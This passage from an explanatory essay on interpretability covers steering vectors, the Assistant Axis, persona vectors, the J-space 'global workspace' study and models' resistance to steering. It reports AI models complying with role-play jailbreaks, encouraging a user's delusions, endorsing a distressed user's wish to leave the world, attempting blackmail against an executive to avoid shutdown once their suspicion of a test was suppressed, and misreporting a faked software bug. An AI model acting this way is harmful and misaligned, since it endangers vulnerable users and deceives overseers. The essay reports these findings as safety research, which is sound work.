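In a reply below the essay, a reader named Erik argued that fine-grained findings can support coarse predictions. Someone who knew that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches ahead and values winning positions could predict that it would play well, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. (One could also predict this from its past games, so knowing the mechanism is most useful where there is no relevant record.) Erik's example for AI safety is a network that computes whether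 it is still in a test environment. If researchers found that computation and changed its result, they might see how the network would behave outside that environment.

Another reader, Beth, pointed out that people predict each other quite well from goals, habits and knowledge, even though nobody can simulate a brain. This supports the top-down view, because goals and habits are coarse variables. A third objection was that calling a system irreducible treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Predictions about new conditions are weak in ecology but strong in chemistry, and it's hard to know in advance whether neural networks will be more like ecology or chemistry.

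Park's argument also supports the top-down view less than it might seem to. His coarse models describe behaviour, but he expects deceptive intent to be a fine-grained property inside the network. On his account, a direction that tracks deception in every tested situation could still fail in a new one. And irreducibility limits prediction more than explanation. The ecologists Park quotes say that scientists can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they couldn't have predicted it.

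### The comparison with biology

Biologists have worked out how a cell copies DNA and builds proteins, even though it contains billions of interacting molecules, so a system's complexity doesn't rule out studying its mechanisms. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that mechanistic interpretability aims to be "the biology of AI". Training, like evolution, produces structures that nobody designed for humans to understand, but biology has made progress without laws as elegant as those of physics. Potts adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because people build them and they are closed, deterministic systems.

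The brain is a less encouraging case. Park cites the Human Brain Project, which spent $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its neurons upwards, and he thinks it failed because of irreducibility. Beren, a reader who had worked in neuroscience, thought that poor management and excessive ambition could explain the failure equally well. Beren, like Kästner and Crook, stresses that experiments are much easier on networks than on brains. Researchers know every connection and the training algorithm, can read all the activations at once, and can repeat an experiment on identical copies. These advantages make localisation easier to test, but they don't guarantee that a large network has parts simple enough to describe.

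Biologists use different levels of description for different purposes. A doctor can use body temperature to detect an infection and a molecular account of the bacterium to choose an antibiotic. The case for studying networks through directions therefore depends more on how well directions predict and control what networks do than on whether networks are complex.

### Finding a direction and steering with it

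The top-down method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend is called *representation engineering*, after a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. In a simple version, researchers write pairs of prompts that ask for opposite behaviour, for example an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. They run the model on all of them, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

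v = average activation on honest prompts − average activation on dishonest prompts

Averaging removes differences that have nothing to do with honesty, provided they are equally common on both sides. If the honest prompts happen to be more polite, v will include politeness. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream as the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the new one, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

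Suppose that the residual stream had only two dimensions. Three honest prompts give the activations (5, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6), with an average of (4, 6). Three dishonest ones give (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), with an average of (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1:

v = (0.6, 0.8)

The position of any activation along v is its projection, ⟨h, v⟩, which one finds by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The honest average has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and the dishonest average has one of 2.2. A new activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, which puts it close to the dishonest examples. Steering with α = 5 gives

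h′ = (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

and a projection of 7.0, close to the honest examples. Nothing has changed at right angles to v.

This small change is effective because many later components read from the residual stream. A neuron with input weights w receives ⟨w, h⟩, so steering changes its input by α⟨w, v⟩. If w is (1, 0), the input rises from 2 to 5. If w is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, the input stays at 1. The addition therefore affects every later unit that is sensitive to v, in proportion to its sensitivity, and has no direct effect on the others.

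Steering too hard causes damage, perhaps partly because it leaves later components with little information about anything except honesty. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it, so a stronger push along v shrinks the rest of the activation. In the example, the part at right angles to v makes up about 45 per cent of the vector's length before steering, 14 per cent with α = 5, and 2 per cent with α = 50.

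### The Assistant Axis

A direction for one trait is useful mainly to someone who already suspects that the trait matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead mapped many characters at once and looked for the main differences between them. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text by all kinds of speakers. Later training teaches it to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where this character lies among the others and how firmly the model stays there.

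The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle or a hive, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, producing 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the words of the answers that played it fully, and separately over those that played it partly, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They collected activations for the default character in the same way, using neutral system prompts or none.

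Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. In all three models, the first component had fantastical or theatrical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluators' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 set by the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the edge, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other leading components. The roles lined up along the first component in nearly the same way in each model, with correlations above 0.92. Later components differed more between models.

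Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis itself with a simple subtraction:

axis = average default activation − average of the fully played roles

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model, where 1 would mean the same direction.

The map is far from a complete description of the model's state. Only 4 to 19 components were enough to explain 70 per cent of the variation among roles, but on ordinary chat responses the components of this "persona space" explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues suppose that much of the rest concerns the content and grammar of the answer.

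**Steering along the axis.** To test whether the axis has any effect, the researchers gave the models roles that they normally play while identifying as an AI. Steering away from the assistant end made them more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen normally named its developer when told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, but when steered it claimed to come from São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, poetic prose.

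Steering the other way, towards the assistant, made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in this test told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, they succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same requests without a jailbreak. Steering lowered the jailbreaks' success rate significantly, usually by making the model give a harmless answer rather than refuse.

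**Drift during conversations.** Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, Qwen began far from the assistant end because of a jailbreak prompt with instructions to sell inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations brought it back, after which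 it refused a harmful request in half of the runs. The apparent drift may therefore be mostly the model's response to users whose messages become steadily more emotional or insistent.

Distance from the assistant also predicted harmful answers, but only moderately. Qwen answered an unrelated question in each of many roles and then received a harmful request. The correlation between its position on the axis during the first answer and the later rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52 across tests, so position explained 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The axis measures how far the model is from its usual character but not which character it has adopted, so an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant even though the demon was more harmful.

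**Capping movement along the axis.** Ordinary steering changes every activation, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum projection, τ, and changed an activation only when it fell below this value:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4, the earlier activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2. The formula therefore adds 2v, which gives (3.2, 2.6), with a projection of 4. An activation of (5, 5) already has a projection of 7, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

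The best value of τ was the 25th percentile of projections in the role-play data, which was also near the average for ordinary assistant answers. Applying this limit in 8 layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama cut the rate of harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using these same evaluations, so the figures are probably somewhat too favourable. The reduction is also relative, so a 60 per cent cut would lower a jailbreak success rate of 80 per cent to 32 per cent.

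The researchers also replayed some troubling conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned their family's concern. The capped model answered more cautiously. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases show that the method can help in long conversations, but the users were simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable available.

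### Changes of character after fine-tuning

Directions may also explain why training on a narrow set of examples can alter a model's character more broadly. Lu and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They report that further training can push a model along these directions, often in unexpected ways, and that persona vectors can detect the resulting changes in behaviour. One can measure such a change by comparing average activations on the same prompts before and after training:

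shift = ⟨average after − average before, v⟩

Suppose a model is trained only on wrong answers to medical questions. Training strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely. If the model already has a direction for careless or deceptive characters, shifting its activations along that direction may be an easy way to fit the examples. Later components read the same direction when the subject is cooking or politics, so the model's answers on those subjects would change too. This account is plausible, but a shift along v doesn't prove that v caused the new behaviour, since training changes many other things.

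Some causal evidence comes from research on models' descriptions of themselves. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour without seeing any examples of it in the prompt. According to Lu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reproduced this effect with a single steering vector. A single direction can therefore produce both a trait and the model's description of it, although fine-tuning may not have worked through that direction alone.

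The Assistant Axis seems to have largely existed before models were trained to be assistants. When Lu and colleagues applied the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama that lacked this training, the models were more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. The training apparently builds on helpful human characters that models had already learned from text. Chen and colleagues also proposed "preventative steering", which applies a vector during fine-tuning to stop an unwanted trait from developing.

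### Where steering works badly

Steering does not work equally well for all behaviours. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried it on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they made a vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the intended behaviour, and the researchers compared steering with simply telling the same model what character to play:

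| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates and doctors | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering is good at adjusting a model's dispositions but poor at supplying knowledge. Steering with a vector for Marie Curie may make an answer sound more like a scientist's without supplying facts about her discoveries.

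Steering also made the answers much less coherent and relevant. Their average coherence was 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting, and their average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Bas and Novak give these as averages over all trials. If they include the strongest settings, at which coherence approached zero, a user who avoided those settings could do considerably better. The intended trait itself usually became stronger at first and then weaker as α increased.

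Steering for hallucination produced a hallucination score more than 60 points higher than prompting did, which they take as a sign that such failures are easy to amplify. This result is hard to interpret because steering also damaged coherence. A model that no longer responds coherently to the question will also tend to make things up, so the score may partly reflect general disruption.

The contrast between dispositions and knowledge may also be too simple. Deng and colleagues exchanged groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, which usually made the model answer questions about one country with facts about another. Their prompts already asked for a particular kind of fact, such as a capital, and they changed features specific to the country. Bas and Novak added one fixed vector at one layer of one small model and expected it to make the model portray a whole person. Steering may therefore be able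 to select a fact that the model is already retrieving, but not to put together a person's biography.

It is also hard to predict whether steering will work. The distance between the positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with steering success (r = −0.045). Bas and Novak cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found many behaviours that could not be steered at any layer or strength, and some for which the vector had the opposite effect. Some models also return to their normal behaviour partway through a steered answer.

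### What a direction explains

A direction can give reliable control and still leave open how the model produces the behaviour. Part of the answer is easy to obtain, because the residual stream is a sum. Its projection onto v is therefore also a sum, with one term for each earlier component:

⟨h, v⟩ = ⟨embedding, v⟩ + Σ ⟨output of component, v⟩

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the activation (2, 1) is the sum of an embedding (1, 0), the output of an attention head (0.5, 1.5) and the output of an MLP block (0.5, −0.5). Their projections onto v are 0.6, 1.5 and −0.1, so the head supplies most of the total of 2.0. To trace the circuit that computes and uses this projection, researchers could then study what the head attends to and find the later units that respond most to v, based on their input weights.

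Successful steering doesn't guarantee that such a circuit exists, because an added vector might affect later layers by a route that the model rarely uses. In that case, v would control the behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it. A better test is to copy only the projection onto v from one normal run into another, which is activation patching restricted to a single direction. Capping comes closer to this test than ordinary steering, because it moves activations only as far as a value typical of the assistant. But Lu and colleagues had to cap many layers at once to get useful effects, perhaps because later components restore what the cap removes or because the model also represents its character along other directions. The researchers doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole assistant character.

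In practice, researchers already combine tools from the two approaches. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the essay that Hendrycks and Hiscott were answering, Amodei describes how Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic had found this feature bottom-up, using a sparse autoencoder, but amplifying it is steering, since each such feature has its own direction in activation space. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability, although Zou and colleagues presented it as an alternative.

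Researchers have so far learned more about a model's character than about its capabilities by studying directions. The cap on the Assistant Axis was near the average for normal answers, so it presumably changed many activations during the mathematics test, yet the scores held up. The model's arithmetic therefore seems fairly robust to changes along this axis. To explain how the model adds, researchers would still have to find the units that fetch the numbers and combine them.

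## Self-control inside the network: the global workspace and resistance to steering

In the steering experiments, researchers chose a direction and pushed the model along it. A network might control itself in a similar way if a few of its internal representations govern what many later parts do. Two studies from 2026 looked for such self-control. One searched Anthropic's Claude models for a small store of information that the rest of the network can use for many purposes. The other pushed models off topic and observed whether they returned to it on their own.

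### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988, tries to explain why people have conscious access to only some of what their brains process. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or maintaining posture, in parallel and largely in isolation. These processes share one small store, the workspace. Information that enters it becomes available to all of them, so a person can talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Other information can still guide behaviour, but only in routine ways.

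A transformer's residual stream resembles such a store, since every later component can read anything in it, from the part of speech of the current word to the topic of the conversation. But a transformer has a workspace in a more interesting sense only if many components use a small part of the stream's contents, while most of the rest serves narrower purposes.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

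In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part, starting from the fact that people can usually put conscious thoughts into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the model's vocabulary, their method finds a direction that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text.

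The method takes its name, the Jacobian lens, from the table of rates of change that mathematicians call a Jacobian. Here the table gives the change in each entry of the final residual stream when one nudges each entry of the stream at an earlier layer. On a single prompt, these rates reflect whatever the model happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged them over 1,000 prompts, over all positions t in each prompt, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

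J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last steps:

token scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that normally turns the final stream into token scores, and "norm" is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the intermediate activation. It gives a similar list in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones, because it doesn't account for how later layers transform the stream.

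Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a *lens vector*, the direction for one token. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so combinations of lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space is the closest approximation to it that can be built this way. This part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

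The J-space behaves like a workspace only in a band of layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Before that band the word lists are mostly noise, and after it they show little except the next word. The early noise could be a failure of the lens, which has to average over many more layers there. But a test without the lens also found a change at the same depth. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they altered the mixture. From about layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had already connected their synergistic core, also in the middle layers, with global workspace theory.)

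### Report, holding, reasoning and reuse

Most of the experiments swap one concept for another. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 0.5 units of the "ant" vector, the swap changes these to 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. In another test, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and they added the "lightning" vector while it read this message. The model reported lightning when it answered, without saying the word earlier.

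When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" appeared in its J-space. Target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction. They also appeared when the model was told to ignore them, though less often than when it was told to think about them. This is only moderate evidence of deliberate control, because merely mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. While the model copied the same sentence and worked out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". This result is harder to explain by mention alone, because neither number was in the prompt.

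To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of cases in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to use the concept before it has the answer, because swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This makes it less likely that the swap works simply because the "spider" vector contains some "8".

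These results don't show that the J-space is special, since other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve the concept. They split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped concepts along each part separately. In a further run, they swapped only the remainder while holding the concept's J-space values fixed, so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space in a later layer.

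| Successful exchanges | Lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

An exchange counts as successful for naming if the new item is among the model's five most likely answers, and for two-step questions if the new answer ranks first. The J-space part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the directions for naming and 10 to 15 per cent for two-step questions, but produced most of the effect. The naming result is less surprising, because the lens picks directions by their influence on words. The two-step result is stronger evidence for a workspace, because the model has to use the concept in a further step before it answers.

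The J-space also contains the intermediate results of some calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers. The lens shows these results but not how the model added 4 and 17. That addition presumably uses something like the lookup-table features and parallel paths that Ameisen and colleagues found in Haiku.

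If the J-space is a shared store, replacing one concept with another there should change the model's answers to many kinds of question. Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of replacing France with China. The model then answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The full test used four kinds of question each for countries, months, animals and number words, and the replacement succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This may be because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in a way that doesn't match the single-token vectors.

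### What the model can do without the J-space

According to workspace theory, routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and, when they asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. However, they had made the swap only at the words of the question, so the model could have taken the language for its continuation from the passage itself.

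An experiment with line lengths avoids this problem because the exchange covered every position. To continue a text with lines of even length, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Numbers were nearly absent from the J-space while the model did this, and exchanging any number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases, but the count enters the J-space only when the model has to state it or reason about it.

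To suppress the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so as to test its reasoning and not merely its speech. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. Under the strongest version of this suppression, its performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero. It fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, writing sonnets and decoding simple ciphers. On school word problems, its performance dropped much less when it could write out its working, which fits the idea that written steps can replace ones held in the J-space.

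Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible, but say they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. Yet scores also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge in which the model has to produce the answer itself. Most of the unaffected tasks provide answer options or a passage to copy from. The difference between recognising an answer and producing one may therefore explain some of the contrast.

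### How closely the J-space matches the theory

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In that version, neurons with long-range connections share the contents of the workspace across the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accept that the J-space makes selected information available for flexible use, which is their main criterion for conscious processing. They also see early signs of their other criterion, self-monitoring. For example, when the model failed to keep a forbidden thought out of its J-space, words such as "damn" and "fail" often appeared there too.

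Dehaene and Naccache had several reservations, and the researchers ran new experiments in response to some of them. In the brain, information enters the workspace by *ignition*. A stimulus just below a threshold causes brief local activity, while one just above it sets off sustained activity in many regions at once. Dehaene and Naccache found no demonstration of this in the first draft. The experiment with mixed country names now shows a similar all-or-nothing switch. The theory also implies that contents compete for limited space in the workspace. Holding a concept in mind made the model only moderately worse at mental arithmetic.

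The J-space also seemed too large to them, because about 25 lens vectors are active at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. But 25 active vectors do not necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of animals, its J-space soon filled with animal names, including some that had not yet appeared in the list. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words the model had read at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

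A transformer also lacks the loops that keep workspace contents active in the brain. It passes each token through its layers once and does nothing between prompts. Dehaene and Naccache allow that the sequence of layers and the model's rereading of its own text could partly stand in for these loops. They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. This matters to them as neuroscientists, but they don't think it affects whether a machine can process information consciously. They give more weight to the model's lack of a body and of lasting memories of past conversations, which probably leaves it without a sense of being a continuous self.

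Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), are more doubtful that the model has a single workspace. They think there is strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens next. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between the two groups. A workspace in the full sense would also have to connect specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any. Han and colleagues' groups of neurons for language and formal reasoning might be candidates, but nobody has shown that these work in isolation.

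The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. With these heads switched off, the model reported planted thoughts in 9 per cent of trials instead of 54, while switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate. The study of the synergistic core needed this kind of layer-matched control. Butlin and colleagues still find the evidence inconclusive because the heads were chosen by average scores, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. They add that the lens selects directions with large effects, so it is not very surprising that these directions influence many parts of the network.

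According to Anthropic's introduction to the commentaries, Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so at least part of the pattern is not unique to Claude.

### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious" in 1995. A state is *access conscious* if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for a person in pain. All the experiments on the J-space concern access consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

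The commentators disagree about how much this distinction matters. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to dissolve once scientists understand in enough detail how brains process conscious information. Butlin and colleagues think the results modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain very uncertain. Workspace theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious states in people, who are all alive and have bodies. If experience requires life or a body, the theory might therefore have left that requirement out.

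With part of the J-space suppressed, Claude described its own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so what Claude writes about itself doesn't settle whether it has any experience.

### Recovering from steering

A system that controls itself should detect when something has pushed it off course. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* with 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they steered it towards an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.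 Another language model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

In one case, the steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions. It began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, even though the steering never stopped. (The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.)

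Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8 per cent of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1 per cent of answers. The scoring did not count answers in which a model returned to the topic without saying so, so other kinds of recovery may be more common. Only Llama-3.3-70B recovered at a substantial rate, and its size, design or training could explain the difference.

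To find features involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues paired each question with its own answer and then with an answer to a different question. They identified 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the share with a successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent.

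Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Without steering, the model never restarted in 7,892 answers, so restarting is not simply a habit.
- Removing random features with similar activity slightly raised the recovery rate, to 4.2 per cent, so the fall was not a general effect of removing features.
- On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features reduced recovery by 30 to 45 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on the questions used to find them.
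- First attempts scored about the same with and without the features, so removing them didn't simply make the answers worse from the start.

In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model needs to detect the steering in order to restart its answer. They gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to an unsteered copy of the model and let it continue. The unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model, and about 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart. The steered model may also be restarting in response to the text alone, without a separate process that monitors its activations.

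It is harder to explain how the steered model stays on topic after the restart. The researchers compared the relevance of three continuations under the same steering. The continuation with no earlier text scored 8.7, the one after an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's correction scored 30.4, and the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance, or the wording of a correction might keep the model on topic better than ordinary text does. Selection may also have inflated the difference, because an episode counts as a recovery only if the later attempt was better, whereas the researchers did not choose the comparison passages for their success.

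Two attempts to strengthen recovery had different results. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and about half of the restarts still succeeded. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but these restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Small sets with wide influence

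The 26 features are only modest evidence for a local control mechanism. Three quarters of the restarts still occur without them, and about half of the features are more active when the text is on topic than when it is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues therefore don't claim to have isolated a monitoring circuit.

The evidence from the J-space is much stronger and extends to complicated decisions. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was going to be shut down and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and its output described the situation as a test in 71 per cent of them. Gurnee and colleagues then removed about 30 lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Mentions of a test fell to 3 per cent of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused on ethical grounds in most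 runs, so its suspicion of a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

Training also changed the contents of the J-space. Haiku 4.5 was trained to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. On a test in which an agent had faked a software bug and then had to report on its work, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it. Removing 176 lens vectors for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to the model without this training.

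These results support both localisation and broad control. The influential representations occupy a band of layers and a small share of the activity there, and researchers can name them and swap them one at a time. But they are located in directions that run through ordinary neurons, rather than in components like the five arithmetic heads. They also depend on the rest of the network. Replacing "spider" with "ant" produces the answer 6 only because other parts of the model supply the number of legs on an ant. The J-space determines what those parts work on. The question the model has to answer plainly affects what enters the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that selects it.

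## Does localisation survive a change of unit or method?

The studies so far have located abilities in heads, neurons, features or directions, but a network's computation need not divide along any of these lines. Many heads and neurons do several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that some representations seem to extend over several layers. If researchers find arithmetic in one place when they examine heads and in another when they examine neurons, or if two sound methods disagree about the heads, then the location they find depends partly on their choice of unit or method.

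### Six tasks, two sizes of unit

Li and Subramani compared components with MLP neurons in five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, finding an object's colour in a short passage, and easy and hard science exam questions. For each task, they took the top tenth of units in each of 1,000 examples and built the task's circuit from those that recurred in at least half. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's units to zero and computed

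specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 70 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 65 points on average, the gap is only 5 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than the other circuits are.

They scored the units with two variants of attribution patching. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, averaged over five points. RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass, in which it treats attention weights and some other quantities as constants.

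| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from one example to the next but are barely specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but hardly recur. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros changed little, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

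### The part played by MLP blocks

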